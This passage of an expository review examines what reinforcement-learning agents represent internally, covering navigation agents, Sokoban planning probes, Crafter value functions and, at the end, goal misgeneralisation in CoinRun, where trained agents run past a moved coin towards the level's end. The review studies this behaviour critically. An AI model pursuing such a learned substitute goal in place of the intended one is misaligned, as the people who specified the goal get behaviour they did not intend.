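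Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate, fairly large network, called a decoder, to draw a floor plan of free and blocked space from an agent's final memory. The plan covered only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where it agreed with the true plan by the total area marked in either. The score averaged 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for a control network with random weights. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a corridor by adding a parallel wall that the agent had never touched. The researchers acknowledge that the decoder had learned what houses are like. A convincing floor plan therefore partly reflects the decoder, but the 20-point difference comes from the agent's training.

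Another decoder estimated where the agent had been earlier in the episode. For positions 100 steps back, its average error was one metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory of an unrelated episode. Estimates from the agent's own memory were less accurate for excursions, which are rough loops in the path, such as a trip into a dead-end room and out again. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agents forget their detours and keep what matters for reaching the goal. That is plausible, but a memory that faded evenly might produce the same errors. When the memory holds little information about a position, the decoder has to rely on what paths usually look like, so it would be less accurate on unusual ones such as excursions.

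### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether an agent could navigate using the contents of the memory. One agent walks from a start S to a target T. The researchers then place a second agent at S, with the same sensors and type of network, and copy the first agent's final memory into it. The second agent learns to reach T by reinforcement learning, using memories that the first agent formed in the training houses. The first agent does not change during this training. The researchers test the agents in houses where neither has trained, so the second agent's only initial information about a house comes from the copied memory.

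| Who makes the trip from S to T | SPL |
|---|---|
| First agent | 62.9% |
| Second agent with the first agent's memory | 85.0% |
| Second agent with an empty memory | about 72% |
| Second agent with memory from an untrained network led along the same path | about 72% |

The 22-point gain over the first agent exaggerates the effect. The second agent attempts only the trips that the first one completed, and excluding the failures would alone raise the first agent's score to about 66 per cent. The fair comparison is with the two controls, and the gain over them is still large, at 13 points in SPL and four in success rate. The untrained-memory control matters most, because there the second agent could have learned to use a random network's fading trace of the path but gained nothing from it. Wijmans and colleagues overstate the result when they add that a blind agent's memories are "as valuable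 as having vision", because the sighted agents with a comparable SPL were in the house for the first time, while the second agent had the benefit of an entire earlier trip.

The transplant worked equally well for the return trip from T to S. In a harder version, the researchers also blanked out the second agent's position and heading, so it had to navigate by the transplanted memory and its own actions. It often reached goals up to five metres away. This was the only experiment in which the network had to do its own path integration, and it needed extra rewards in training to learn to turn the right way.

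The transplant is limited as a test of concept transfer. The network that formed the representation stays frozen, as in the invented key-finding example, but in that example only a new output layer could learn. Here a whole recurrent network is trained to read the memory, and it could probably decipher almost any consistent code. The transplant therefore shows that the memory contains usable information about the house and that this information changes where an agent goes, but not whether the first agent could use its own memory for a new errand. Giving a blind agent a second goal in the same house, with and without its memory, would test this, much like the change of goal in XLand.

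### A map or a tidied-up route

Wijmans and colleagues use "map" to mean a spatial representation that supports intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They note that the neuroscientists O'Keefe and Nadel define a cognitive map more strictly, as one that lets an animal reach a goal from any starting point without being told its own location. The blind agents, by contrast, always receive their coordinates from the simulator.

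Something simpler than a map, a remembered list of places along the way with the loops cut out, could explain much of the result. The researchers marked excursions by hand in 216 episodes and found that 62 per cent of the episodes had at least one, with an average length of 8.2 metres. Skipping these would save the second agent a lot of walking, and by the researchers' measure it did skip them, far more than the controls did. An agent that knows its coordinates could also follow such a list backwards, which would account for the return trip.

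The best evidence for more than a list is that the second agent left the first one's path. On trips where the first agent had done worse than average, the second was typically 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the old path on the way out, and 0.55 metres on the way back. A single step is 0.25 metres. These averages may include some real shortcuts across open rooms, but cutting the corners of a remembered route would produce small deviations too. A third destination would help to decide the matter, for example a dead-end room that the first agent had entered and left again. A map of the house should include that room and a tidied-up route should not. If the agents really do forget their excursions, the second agent ought to fail. (The same doubt, whether a network has stored routes or a layout, hangs over maps in transformers trained on routes.)

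The result also depends on the agent being blind. When Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera, they got mixed results. The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on the overlap measure, 42.9 per cent against 40.1, but lower on average accuracy for free and blocked space, 53.1 per cent against 61.8. They could not run the transplant because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path, which leaves no room for improvement. They conjecture that an agent builds a map only when the task has no easier solution. If so, a sighted agent's success at navigation is weak evidence that it has built a map.

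### A maze agent that sees nine squares

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) studies an agent with partial sight. The agent moves through a maze of 10 by 10 squares, about 30 per cent of them blocked at random, and sees only the three-by-three patch around itself. It receives no coordinates, so any sense of position has to come from its recurrent memory. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact and tries again.

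Training used an evolution strategy. In each generation, 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network ran through 200 new mazes, and the weights then moved towards those of the copies whose final path was shortest. After about 8,000 generations, the agent reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 unseen mazes, with a path optimality of 0.92 on its last attempt. It typically wanders at first, then takes shorter and shorter routes. As with AdA, this improvement could come from knowing the layout or from repeating the moves that worked.

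To look for spatial concepts, Jin and Jia compared the network's activity with the shapes of its paths. They turned each path into a small greyscale image of 21 by 21 pixels, brightest on the path and fading with distance from it, so that similar paths give similar images. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which searches for weighted sums of two sets of measurements that rise and fall together. If $X$ holds the activity of the 128 memory units and $Y$ the 441 pixel values, the method finds weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ that maximise

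$$\rho_i = \text{corr}(X a_i,\, Y b_i)$$

with each new pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first ten correlations all exceeded 0.8.

That is high, even for a method that picks the most favourable combinations. With 4,000 samples, unrelated noise of this size would give a top correlation of about 0.5 if the same samples were used for both fitting and scoring. The control is less satisfactory. Jin and Jia report correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, but the caption to their baseline figure describes strong correlations in the first few pairs, followed by a rapid drop. The baseline in the figure also differs from an ordinary untrained network because it forces some units to produce the right actions and fills the others with noise.

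A larger difficulty is that the sequence of moves fully determines the shape of a path. A network that stored "right, right, up, right" but had no concept of direction or distance would also line up with the images. The way the researchers collected the activity makes this more likely, because they repeatedly fed the network a fixed loop of observations from a good path and kept only the runs in which its actions matched that path.

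The researchers then took the memory state associated with the best path through a maze and put it into the agent as it began that maze. Agents normally settled on a stable route after about 250 steps, but with the injected state they settled after about 50. They still settled after about 50 when the researchers randomised everything in the injected state except the dimensions that aligned best with the paths. When the researchers randomised those dimensions and kept the rest, agents again took about 250 steps.

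This amounts to another memory transplant, and it is in one respect a stricter test than the one in the blind agents, because the receiving network was not trained to read injected memories. It is good evidence that the aligned dimensions contain information the agent uses. The paper's introduction also claims that disturbing these dimensions doubles path length and halves success, but the histograms show only settling times. By that measure, the disturbed agents did no worse than agents that had received no injection. The disturbance therefore removed the benefit of the injection, but it is unclear whether it harmed ordinary navigation.

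The disturbance is also not specific enough to show a spatial concept. Jin and Jia chose the dimensions because they fit whole paths, so scrambling them removes direction, distance and any stored list of moves together. A better experiment would rotate only the encoded direction of the goal, as in the key-finding example. It would also help to block the best path just after the injection, because an agent that encodes the goal's direction and distance could go round the obstacle, while one that replays moves would go off course.

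### Grid-like units and the targets that produce them

Researchers had looked for spatial codes in single units long before these studies, using cells in the mammalian brain as their model. Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that a recurrent network trained to track its position developed units resembling grid cells. They then built a navigation agent that used this network and found that the grid-like code helped it navigate. Many readers took the result as evidence that networks trained to track their position will develop the brain's solution on their own.

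Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested that reading by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received its velocity at every moment and had to report its position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The researchers varied the architecture, the training method and especially the form of the answer. Most networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough score to count as having them.

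The form of the answer made the difference. Networks that reported plain coordinates never produced grids. Nor did networks whose output units each stood for a place and became more active the closer the agent was to it. Grids appeared almost exclusively when the training targets also suppressed each output unit in a ring around its place. An older theory of grid cells explains why. Suppose that units excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further off, so that the effect of one unit on another at distance $\Delta x$ is

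$$f(\Delta x) = \alpha_E\, e^{-\Delta x^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-\Delta x^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

where $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_I$ are the strengths of excitation and inhibition and $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$ their widths. In one dimension, and with inhibition wide and strong enough, such a network most amplifies a pattern of spatial frequency $k^*$, where

$$k^{*2} = \frac{2}{\sigma_I^2 - \sigma_E^2}\,\ln\frac{\alpha_I\sigma_I^3}{\alpha_E\sigma_E^3}$$

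Activity can settle into evenly spaced peaks only with inhibition, because without it the most amplified frequency, $k^*$, is zero and no pattern repeats. Doubling both widths halves $k^*$ and so doubles the spacing. Training on targets with a suppressed ring has roughly the same effect as building this interaction into the network. As expected, Schaeffer and colleagues found that grid spacing grew with the target width the programmer had chosen.

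The grids were also fragile. Real place cells respond over areas of different sizes, and often in several places. When the researchers gave the targets these features, the networks still tracked position accurately but the grids disappeared. In the 2018 network, Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids without dropout, which switches off units at random during training. They also cite work by Sorscher and colleagues, who could not distinguish the network's hexagonal patterns from filtered noise.

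Sorscher and colleagues nevertheless believe that trained networks can explain grid cells. Their theory, which they defended in a reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, predicts which targets lead to grids when activity in the network cannot go below zero. The large experiment supported half of this prediction. No grids appeared with targets outside the range the theory allows, but most networks trained on targets within that range also failed to form them. In one dense search, only one of 1,086 runs beat the standard grid-forming set-up, and two repeats of that run with different random seeds did not. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concluded from further tests that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell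 and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, reviewed the theories and interpreted grid cells as high-fidelity codes for path integration under biological constraints. That fits the large experiment reasonably well, since an artificial network need not share those constraints.

Grid-like units may reflect the training targets, so finding them in an agent does not establish that it has a sense of position. An agent may also have that sense without them, since most of the networks tracked their position accurately without grid-like units. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports such units in networks that classify images, a task with no position to track.

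### Place-like units without training

Place-like units are even easier to find. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* reports many units that met the usual criteria for place cells, head-direction cells and border cells in vision networks, both those trained to recognise objects and those with random weights. A linear readout could recover a viewer's location from these networks. When the researchers removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and refitted the readout, its accuracy hardly changed, and removing the same number of units at random had about the same effect.

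Reviewers objected that these units poorly matched real cells. Most of the place-like units depended on which way the viewer faced, and rodent cells of these types keep working in the dark. The vision networks also had no reported grid cells. These are fair criticisms of any conclusion about brains, but they don't justify treating a place-like unit in an artificial agent as evidence of spatial awareness.

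An earlier study gives another reason to distrust such units. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses about how the brain solves hard navigation problems* (2016), recurrent networks learned to work out their location, and some of their units responded reliably to particular places. But the units that most influenced the network's answer tended to be less selective, so a researcher looking for place cells would have picked out the wrong units.

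The main findings about blind agents hold up against this criticism because they do not rest on the tuning of single units. A place-like unit would be uninformative in these agents, since position is one of their inputs. The evidence comes instead from the floor plans and the transplant, where a network with random weights did clearly worse. The designers also set no spatial targets that could have built in the result. The collision result and the claim about forgotten detours are less secure because they lack an untrained control. The sighted agent's floor plans fail the test on one of the two measures. Jin and Jia's correlations are open to the criticism, but their injection experiment is not, because it tests how the memory affects behaviour.

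### How one shortcut changes what an agent encodes

If tuned units arise so easily, it is more useful to track which representations grow as an agent gets better at its task. Liu and Borisyuk (2024) did this in a single simple maze in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has to reach a hidden target at the end of a corridor. A pink wall blocks a shortcut into the corridor, except in a fraction $p$ of episodes, when the wall is absent. They trained each agent with one value of $p$ and tested frozen copies of it at 36 points during training.

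All the agents quickly learned the long way round. Learning to use the shortcut took longer and depended on the probability $p$ that it was open. By the end of training, agents took an open shortcut about half the time with $p=0.1$, and almost always with $p$ at 0.3 or more. Activity that varied smoothly with location developed early and levelled off long before the agents learned to use the shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk infer that stable spatial activity is necessary for basic navigation but not enough for more advanced strategies. The first half of that inference is weaker than it looks, because an agent that has learned a fixed route passes each spot facing the same way and sees the same view, so its activity there becomes more consistent even if it has no better idea of where it is.

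At first, agents that saw the pink wall more often represented it better, but agents with a higher $p$, which saw it less often, later overtook them. These agents had learned to use the shortcut, and whether the wall was there determined which way they should go. What an agent encodes thus seems to depend more on what is useful for its task than on what it sees, much as in Gomez and colleagues' example of the electric car.

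Liu and Borisyuk also compared the network's overall activity before the agent entered the corridor, on trips that later used the shortcut and trips that took the long way. The two sets of activity grew further apart as the agents improved, even though they covered many of the same locations. The same happened when the researchers looked only at episodes with the shortcut open, so the sight of the pink wall cannot fully explain the difference. The network appears to encode the route the agent is about to take as well as its location. Liu and Borisyuk did not alter that activity to see whether the agent would change its route. They also trained and tested every agent in the same maze, so the study does not show whether the route code or the wall code would work in another.

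## Whether agents in Sokoban and Crafter use what they represent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) altered an agent's encoded route to see whether its behaviour would change, an experiment that Liu and Borisyuk's study lacked. The agent plays the puzzle game Sokoban and is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its actions. If it looks ahead, it must have learned to do so while learning to collect reward.

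### A game in which mistakes are permanent

Each Sokoban board in this study is an 8-by-8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it. It cannot pull a box or push two at once, so it cannot move a box out of a corner. The agent earns 10 points for finishing the board and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and 0.01 for every step. A push that earns a point can make the board unsolvable.

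The agent follows a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers, each an 8-by-8 grid with 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates each square by combining information from the three-by-three patch around it with a summary of the whole board, using the same patch weights for every square. The network makes three passes, called ticks, through its three layers before each move. After 250 million training steps on 900,000 boards, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of unseen boards of the same kind.

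This design gives the agent a spatial layout before training starts. Each square of the board has a matching place in memory, and a rule learned for one square largely carries over to the others. The blind navigation agents had to find their own way of storing the layout of a house. The Sokoban agent also sees the whole board, so it doesn't need to track its position or remember things out of view. Sokoban can show whether an agent represents routes and obstacles, but it doesn't test the other abilities that make up spatial awareness.

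### Two concepts for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans in Sokoban would represent two things about each square:

- **Agent approach direction** ($C_A$): whether the agent will step onto the square again in this episode and, if so, in which direction it will be moving the next time it does.
- **Box push direction** ($C_B$): whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

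Each concept gives a square one of five labels: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER. The paper describes $C_A$ as the direction "from which" the agent arrives, but it also states that the labels follow the agent's movement, as they do in its diagrams. An agent that enters a square from the left is moving right, so the label is RIGHT. Both concepts describe the future, so the researchers could assign the labels only after an episode ended.

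For each square, a linear probe takes the 32 numbers $g$ that one layer holds there and computes a score for each label $k$:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The highest score wins. Most squares are NEVER, so a probe that always answered NEVER would look accurate. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a label's predictions that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of its true cases that the probe finds):

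$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They averaged it over the five labels, weighting each equally. By this measure, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's direction, depending on the layer, and 0.87 to 0.93 for the box's. Probes that saw only the contents of the same square on the board scored 0.23 and 0.25.

That baseline is too easy to beat, because one square's contents reveal almost nothing about where the agent will go, while the network has already mixed in information from other squares. Probes that saw a three-by-three patch of the board reached 0.46 and 0.52, still far behind. An untrained network would be a fairer control, since it mixes information in the same way. The closest evidence comes from copies of the network that Bush and colleagues saved during training. Probe scores rose steeply over the early copies, which suggests that training matters, although a barely trained agent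 also moves erratically, which makes its future moves harder to predict from any input.

It was unclear whether Jin and Jia's maze agent had stored a layout or just a list of moves. Bush and colleagues tested for such a list in their Sokoban agent by training probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The Sokoban agent therefore does not seem to store its plan as a list of moves, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

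### One small board

The board below is a simplified version of a type that Bush and colleagues designed. A is the agent, B a box, T a target, # a wall and a dot an empty square.

```
#######
###T###
###B###
###.###
###.###
###T###
#..B..#
#..A..#
#######
```

The agent should first go round to the left of the near box, push it right, walk up the corridor and push the far box onto its target. It can then come back for the near box. The obvious first move, pushing the near box up onto the near target, earns a point but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box.

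The two plans give different labels. In the good plan, the near box's square is labeled RIGHT for both concepts, because the agent will step onto it moving right and push the box right. The near target is labeled UP for $C_A$, because the agent will walk over it into the corridor. In the bad plan, the near box's square is labeled UP for both concepts, and the near target is labeled NEVER for $C_A$.

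On boards like this with a long corridor, the agent normally makes the obvious move and fails. Bush and colleagues forced it to stand still for up to five steps before its first move. Each of these steps gave the network three more ticks. In the examples they show, the decoded plan at first leads straight into the near box, while a path grows backwards from the far box down the corridor. Once that path reaches the near target, the plan for the near box changes. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the boards when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. A search that spreads a few squares at a time would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit.

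The same thing happens on ordinary boards, though less neatly. Across 1,000 episodes in which the agent stood still for five steps, the decoded plan predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks went by. In hand-picked examples, plans grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some, the agent first plans a short route for a box and then abandons that route, apparently because it could not get behind the box to push it that way. The decoded plans often contain mistakes, mostly in the agent's own path.

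### Changing the plan

A probe that reads a plan can also be used to write one. To make a square's activity look more like label $k$, Bush and colleagues added that label's probe weights to it:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers designed 200 boards on which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 on which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the vector for NEVER to the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent took the long route and solved the board. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

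| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is close to the rotated-direction test proposed for the key-finding agent. The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their results varied enormously. Evidently, disturbing every square of the short path can make the agent avoid it, whatever the disturbance encodes. When the researchers left out the NEVER part, success fell much further for the agent's path than for the box's route. The high success rates for the agent's path therefore depend a good deal on steering the agent away from the short path.

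The corridor boards provide better evidence. Without extra time, the agent solved none of a set of 200. The researchers then added one part of the good plan to the network, either UP on the near target for $C_A$ or a sideways push on the near box for $C_B$. At suitable layers and strengths, this let the agent solve boards that it otherwise failed. Damage to the network is unlikely to explain this, since it would probably not improve the agent's play. In the second layer, changing the agent's path worked well, but changing the box's direction did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, changing the box's direction worked better than changing the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans at the second layer, or between the second and third.

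### Boards unlike the training boards

Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on boards it would not have seen in training. With five or six boxes and targets instead of four, it still formed plans that linked them. When a new wall blocked its planned route after the first step, it found another. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it switched to that route in three of the five examples shown and kept to its old plan in the other two. It even formed plans on boards that did not contain the agent, though it sometimes lost them after many steps.

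The single-square probes came from ordinary boards, so the network seems to represent a planned push the same way when the board changes. But the evidence consists of examples rather than success rates, and the task is always to get boxes onto targets. Researchers could test whether the concepts can serve another purpose by freezing the network and training a new output layer to walk to a marked square or push boxes off targets.

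Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a few related agents, including one with a different architecture and, in preliminary results, one that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. They trained their own network with the same architecture for two billion steps, on boards of 10 by 10 squares including the outer wall. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers inspected all of them and could read many without a probe. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. They classed 59 channels as path channels, which together hold the plan.

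The plan takes shape as follows:

1. Boxes, targets and the agent switch on path channels in the squares next to them.
2. Learned weights copy this activity one square further along the channel's direction. Some extend a path forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a target. Weaker weights pass activity to a channel for another direction, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot go straight on.
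3. Walls produce negative activity. The same weights carry it back along the path, which erases the last few squares and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger wins.

The weights in the second step are part of an internal world model, because they encode where a push will leave a box. A theorem discussed later implies that sufficiently general agents must encode something of this kind. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by changing the negative activity at a wall to positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall, which is the mistake their account predicts.

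They also wiped what each group of channels carried over from the previous step. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of boards solved by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differ in size, they then wiped 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

The results suggest that probes can miss part of what determines the agent's actions. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different action, editing its agent-movement channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the kind of probe used in earlier work. For box movements, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. The researchers argue that probes put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

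To test the network on larger boards, the researchers replaced its output layer, which only fits the training size, with a readout of 135 weights that they could apply to any board. On boards with a long zigzag path, the network solved sizes up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, because activity faded before the two ends of the plan could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. The rule for extending a path therefore still applied on larger boards, but training on small ones had left it too weak to carry a plan across them.

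The four other networks they trained developed similar channels and weights. The account still leaves 21 channels unlabelled and does not explain why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Value estimates in Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for knowledge of a game's rules in another model-free agent. It plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a new map in every episode. The agent earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and mining a diamond. Gaining or losing a unit of health adds or subtracts 0.1 points. The agent sees only its surroundings and has no memory.

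The researchers left the trained network alone and edited its input, one item at a time, to see how the value estimate $V$ changed. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took the moment just before the agent mined its first diamond and made versions with and without each of the two. If the value function reflects the rule, the version with both should rank highest:

$$V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) > \max\{V(\text{diamond only}),\ V(\text{pickaxe only}),\ V(\text{neither})\}$$

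They left out cases in which the agent could have made a new pickaxe on the spot. They ran the same test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and then compared ripe plants, which the agent can eat, with unripe ones.

| Test | Cases ranked as expected | Share | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe | 3,330 of 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe | 5,757 of 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
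| Ripe plant over unripe | 1,870 of 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |

The highest figure is the least informative, because in every plant case the agent was about to eat. The value function therefore only had to link the sight of fruit with an imminent reward.

The pickaxe tests are more demanding, but a value function could pass them without representing the rule. In an invented example, a visible diamond always adds 0.5 to the estimate and an iron pickaxe always adds 0.1, whether or not the other is there. The version with both still ranks highest. A stricter test would compare how much the diamond adds with and without the pickaxe. A value function that simply added up its inputs would fail it. Naderi and colleagues made such comparisons for water and food. They expected visible water to add most when both health and the internal water level were low, and it did in 82.25 per cent of cases. For cows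 and hunger, the figure was 83.24 per cent.

The same method showed that the value function relies heavily on the inventory as a shortcut for estimating progress. The value estimate starts high and falls towards zero as the agent collects achievements, which makes sense because few rewards remain, but an agent without memory has to judge its progress from what it can see. When the researchers swapped inventories between an early and a late moment of the same episode, the late inventory lowered the estimate at both moments in 89.1 per cent of 10,000 episodes. The shortcut can outweigh a rule of the game, as the value function typically rates a scene with stone lower when the agent has a wooden pickaxe, even though collecting stone requires one.

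In 69.0 per cent of the episodes, the agent ended by walking into lava. Naderi and colleagues describe this in terms of depression and suicide, but the reward offers a plainer explanation. Lava ends the episode at no cost, while staying alive risks losing health. Health can come back, but with a discount factor of 0.99, losing a unit now and regaining it ten steps later is worth

$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.01$$

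Once few achievements are left, the agent can do better by ending the episode than by continuing. Just before the agent entered the lava, the value estimate was negative in 71.84 per cent of cases. Some of the remaining deaths may have been accidents. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 points for dying, stopped walking into lava and did better at the two hardest achievements.

The study tests the value function, which the agent doesn't use when it plays. In this kind of training, the value function helps adjust the policy, and the policy alone picks the actions. An agent might therefore correctly estimate that a diamond is worthless without a pickaxe and still walk up to it, much as some language-model agents represent values that they don't act on. Recording the agent's actions after each edit would show whether its behaviour follows the same rules as its value estimates.

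The study also does not show that anything would carry over to another game. The maps vary, but a diamond always requires an iron pickaxe, and the main results come from a single training run. These results also have little to do with spatial awareness, since the agent has no memory and cannot keep track of anything outside its view, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

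Bush and colleagues started from two concepts that suited Sokoban, and Naderi and colleagues started from rules they already knew. Researchers using such methods must first guess what to look for, though the results can rule out a guess, as they did with the probes for future actions.

One way round this is to inspect everything, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their network's 96 channels. They found that the network uses separate channels for pushes within about ten steps and for later ones, which lets it plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions. Bush and colleagues' box concept records only the next push, so it cannot represent such a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network tends to choose shorter routes only because those usually connect first. When the researchers gave it two half-finished routes with equal gaps, it chose the 13-square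 route over the 7-square one. The inspection took a lot of manual work, even though the network is small and its memory is laid out like the board.

Another approach is to measure which parts of the input affect a network's predictions before deciding what concepts they represent. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this with networks trained explicitly to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. One of them divides each image into 16 patches and encodes each patch as a token, a discrete code. Zhang replaced one token at a time, in three different ways, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. All three ways gave nearly the same ranking, and in Breakout the patch that covered the score and some of the bricks affected the predictions most. This method does not require choosing a concept beforehand, but it identifies only a part of the image, so the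 result does not show whether the network was using the score or the bricks.

Crafter would allow a finer version because its input consists of separate symbols. Researchers could edit each kind of symbol in turn, without predicting the result, and rank the symbols by their effect on the value estimate. This should have revealed the inventory's effect even if no one had suspected it. Editing one symbol at a time would miss rules that depend on combinations, such as a diamond with a pickaxe. But the game's 34 kinds of symbol make 561 pairs and 5,984 triples, so a computer could still test them all. A game with camera images would have no such list of symbols to test.

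Examining failed predictions is an easier way to find clues. The stone test gave the opposite of the predicted result because the inventory outweighed the rule, and the 810 iron cases that broke the expected order may have something in common too. But a prediction can fail only where the expected concept and the actual one lead to different predictions. In ordinary play, a full inventory nearly always coincides with a late stage of the game, so separating the two required an artificial swap.

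## Agents in CoinRun and mazes that learned an unintended concept

The platform game CoinRun also has two features that normally coincide, the coin and the end of the level, which can be separated just by moving the coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the layout varies, but the coin is always at the end.

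### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places within the agent's reach. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In *CoinRun videos*, a set of recordings from a later replication, the agent reaches the end without the coin, and time eventually runs out with no reward.

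This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues define so as to exclude mere incompetence. The agent must earn little reward in the test, and its path $\tau$ must be more probable for an agent with some goal than for one with none:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages over policies that pursue various goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ over policies that react to what they see without pursuing anything. The researchers checked the definition on scripted paths in a small grid. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was above 0.999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun is based on the agents' behaviour.

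Scores alone can understate the failure. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with the same training collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline that ignored the coin still collected it in 55.50 per cent, presumably because the coin often lay on the way. The difference may only reflect the agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava.

If the agents were not pursuing the coin, they might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so the policy seems to follow a direction. However, the network's value estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, just before it went through. In a separate test on 950 images, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The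 policy and the value estimate had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, a kind of mismatch that the Crafter study could not rule out.

### Why more layouts did not help

It may seem odd that 100,000 levels could leave an agent with no interest in the one object that earned it points. A small calculation, adapted from an example in Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Understanding RL Vision*, shows why. Suppose the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and that the network computes this rise as

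$$\Delta V = a\,c + b\,w$$

where $c$ is 1 if the coin is in view and $w$ is 1 if the end wall is, and both are otherwise 0. In training, $c$ and $w$ are always equal, so only the sum $a+b$ affects the result. Setting $a=b=1$ works, but so does $a=3$ with $b=-1$, or $a=0$ with $b=2$, which ignores the coin altogether. Every additional level repeats the same equation. A level with the coin in the middle is different, because there $c=1$ while $w=0$, and $a$ has to account for the reward by itself.

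The varied layouts taught the agents to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but which of these solutions an agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour substitutes that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback, and "move right" is a very simple policy.

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, each with a larger share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A share of just 2 per cent greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

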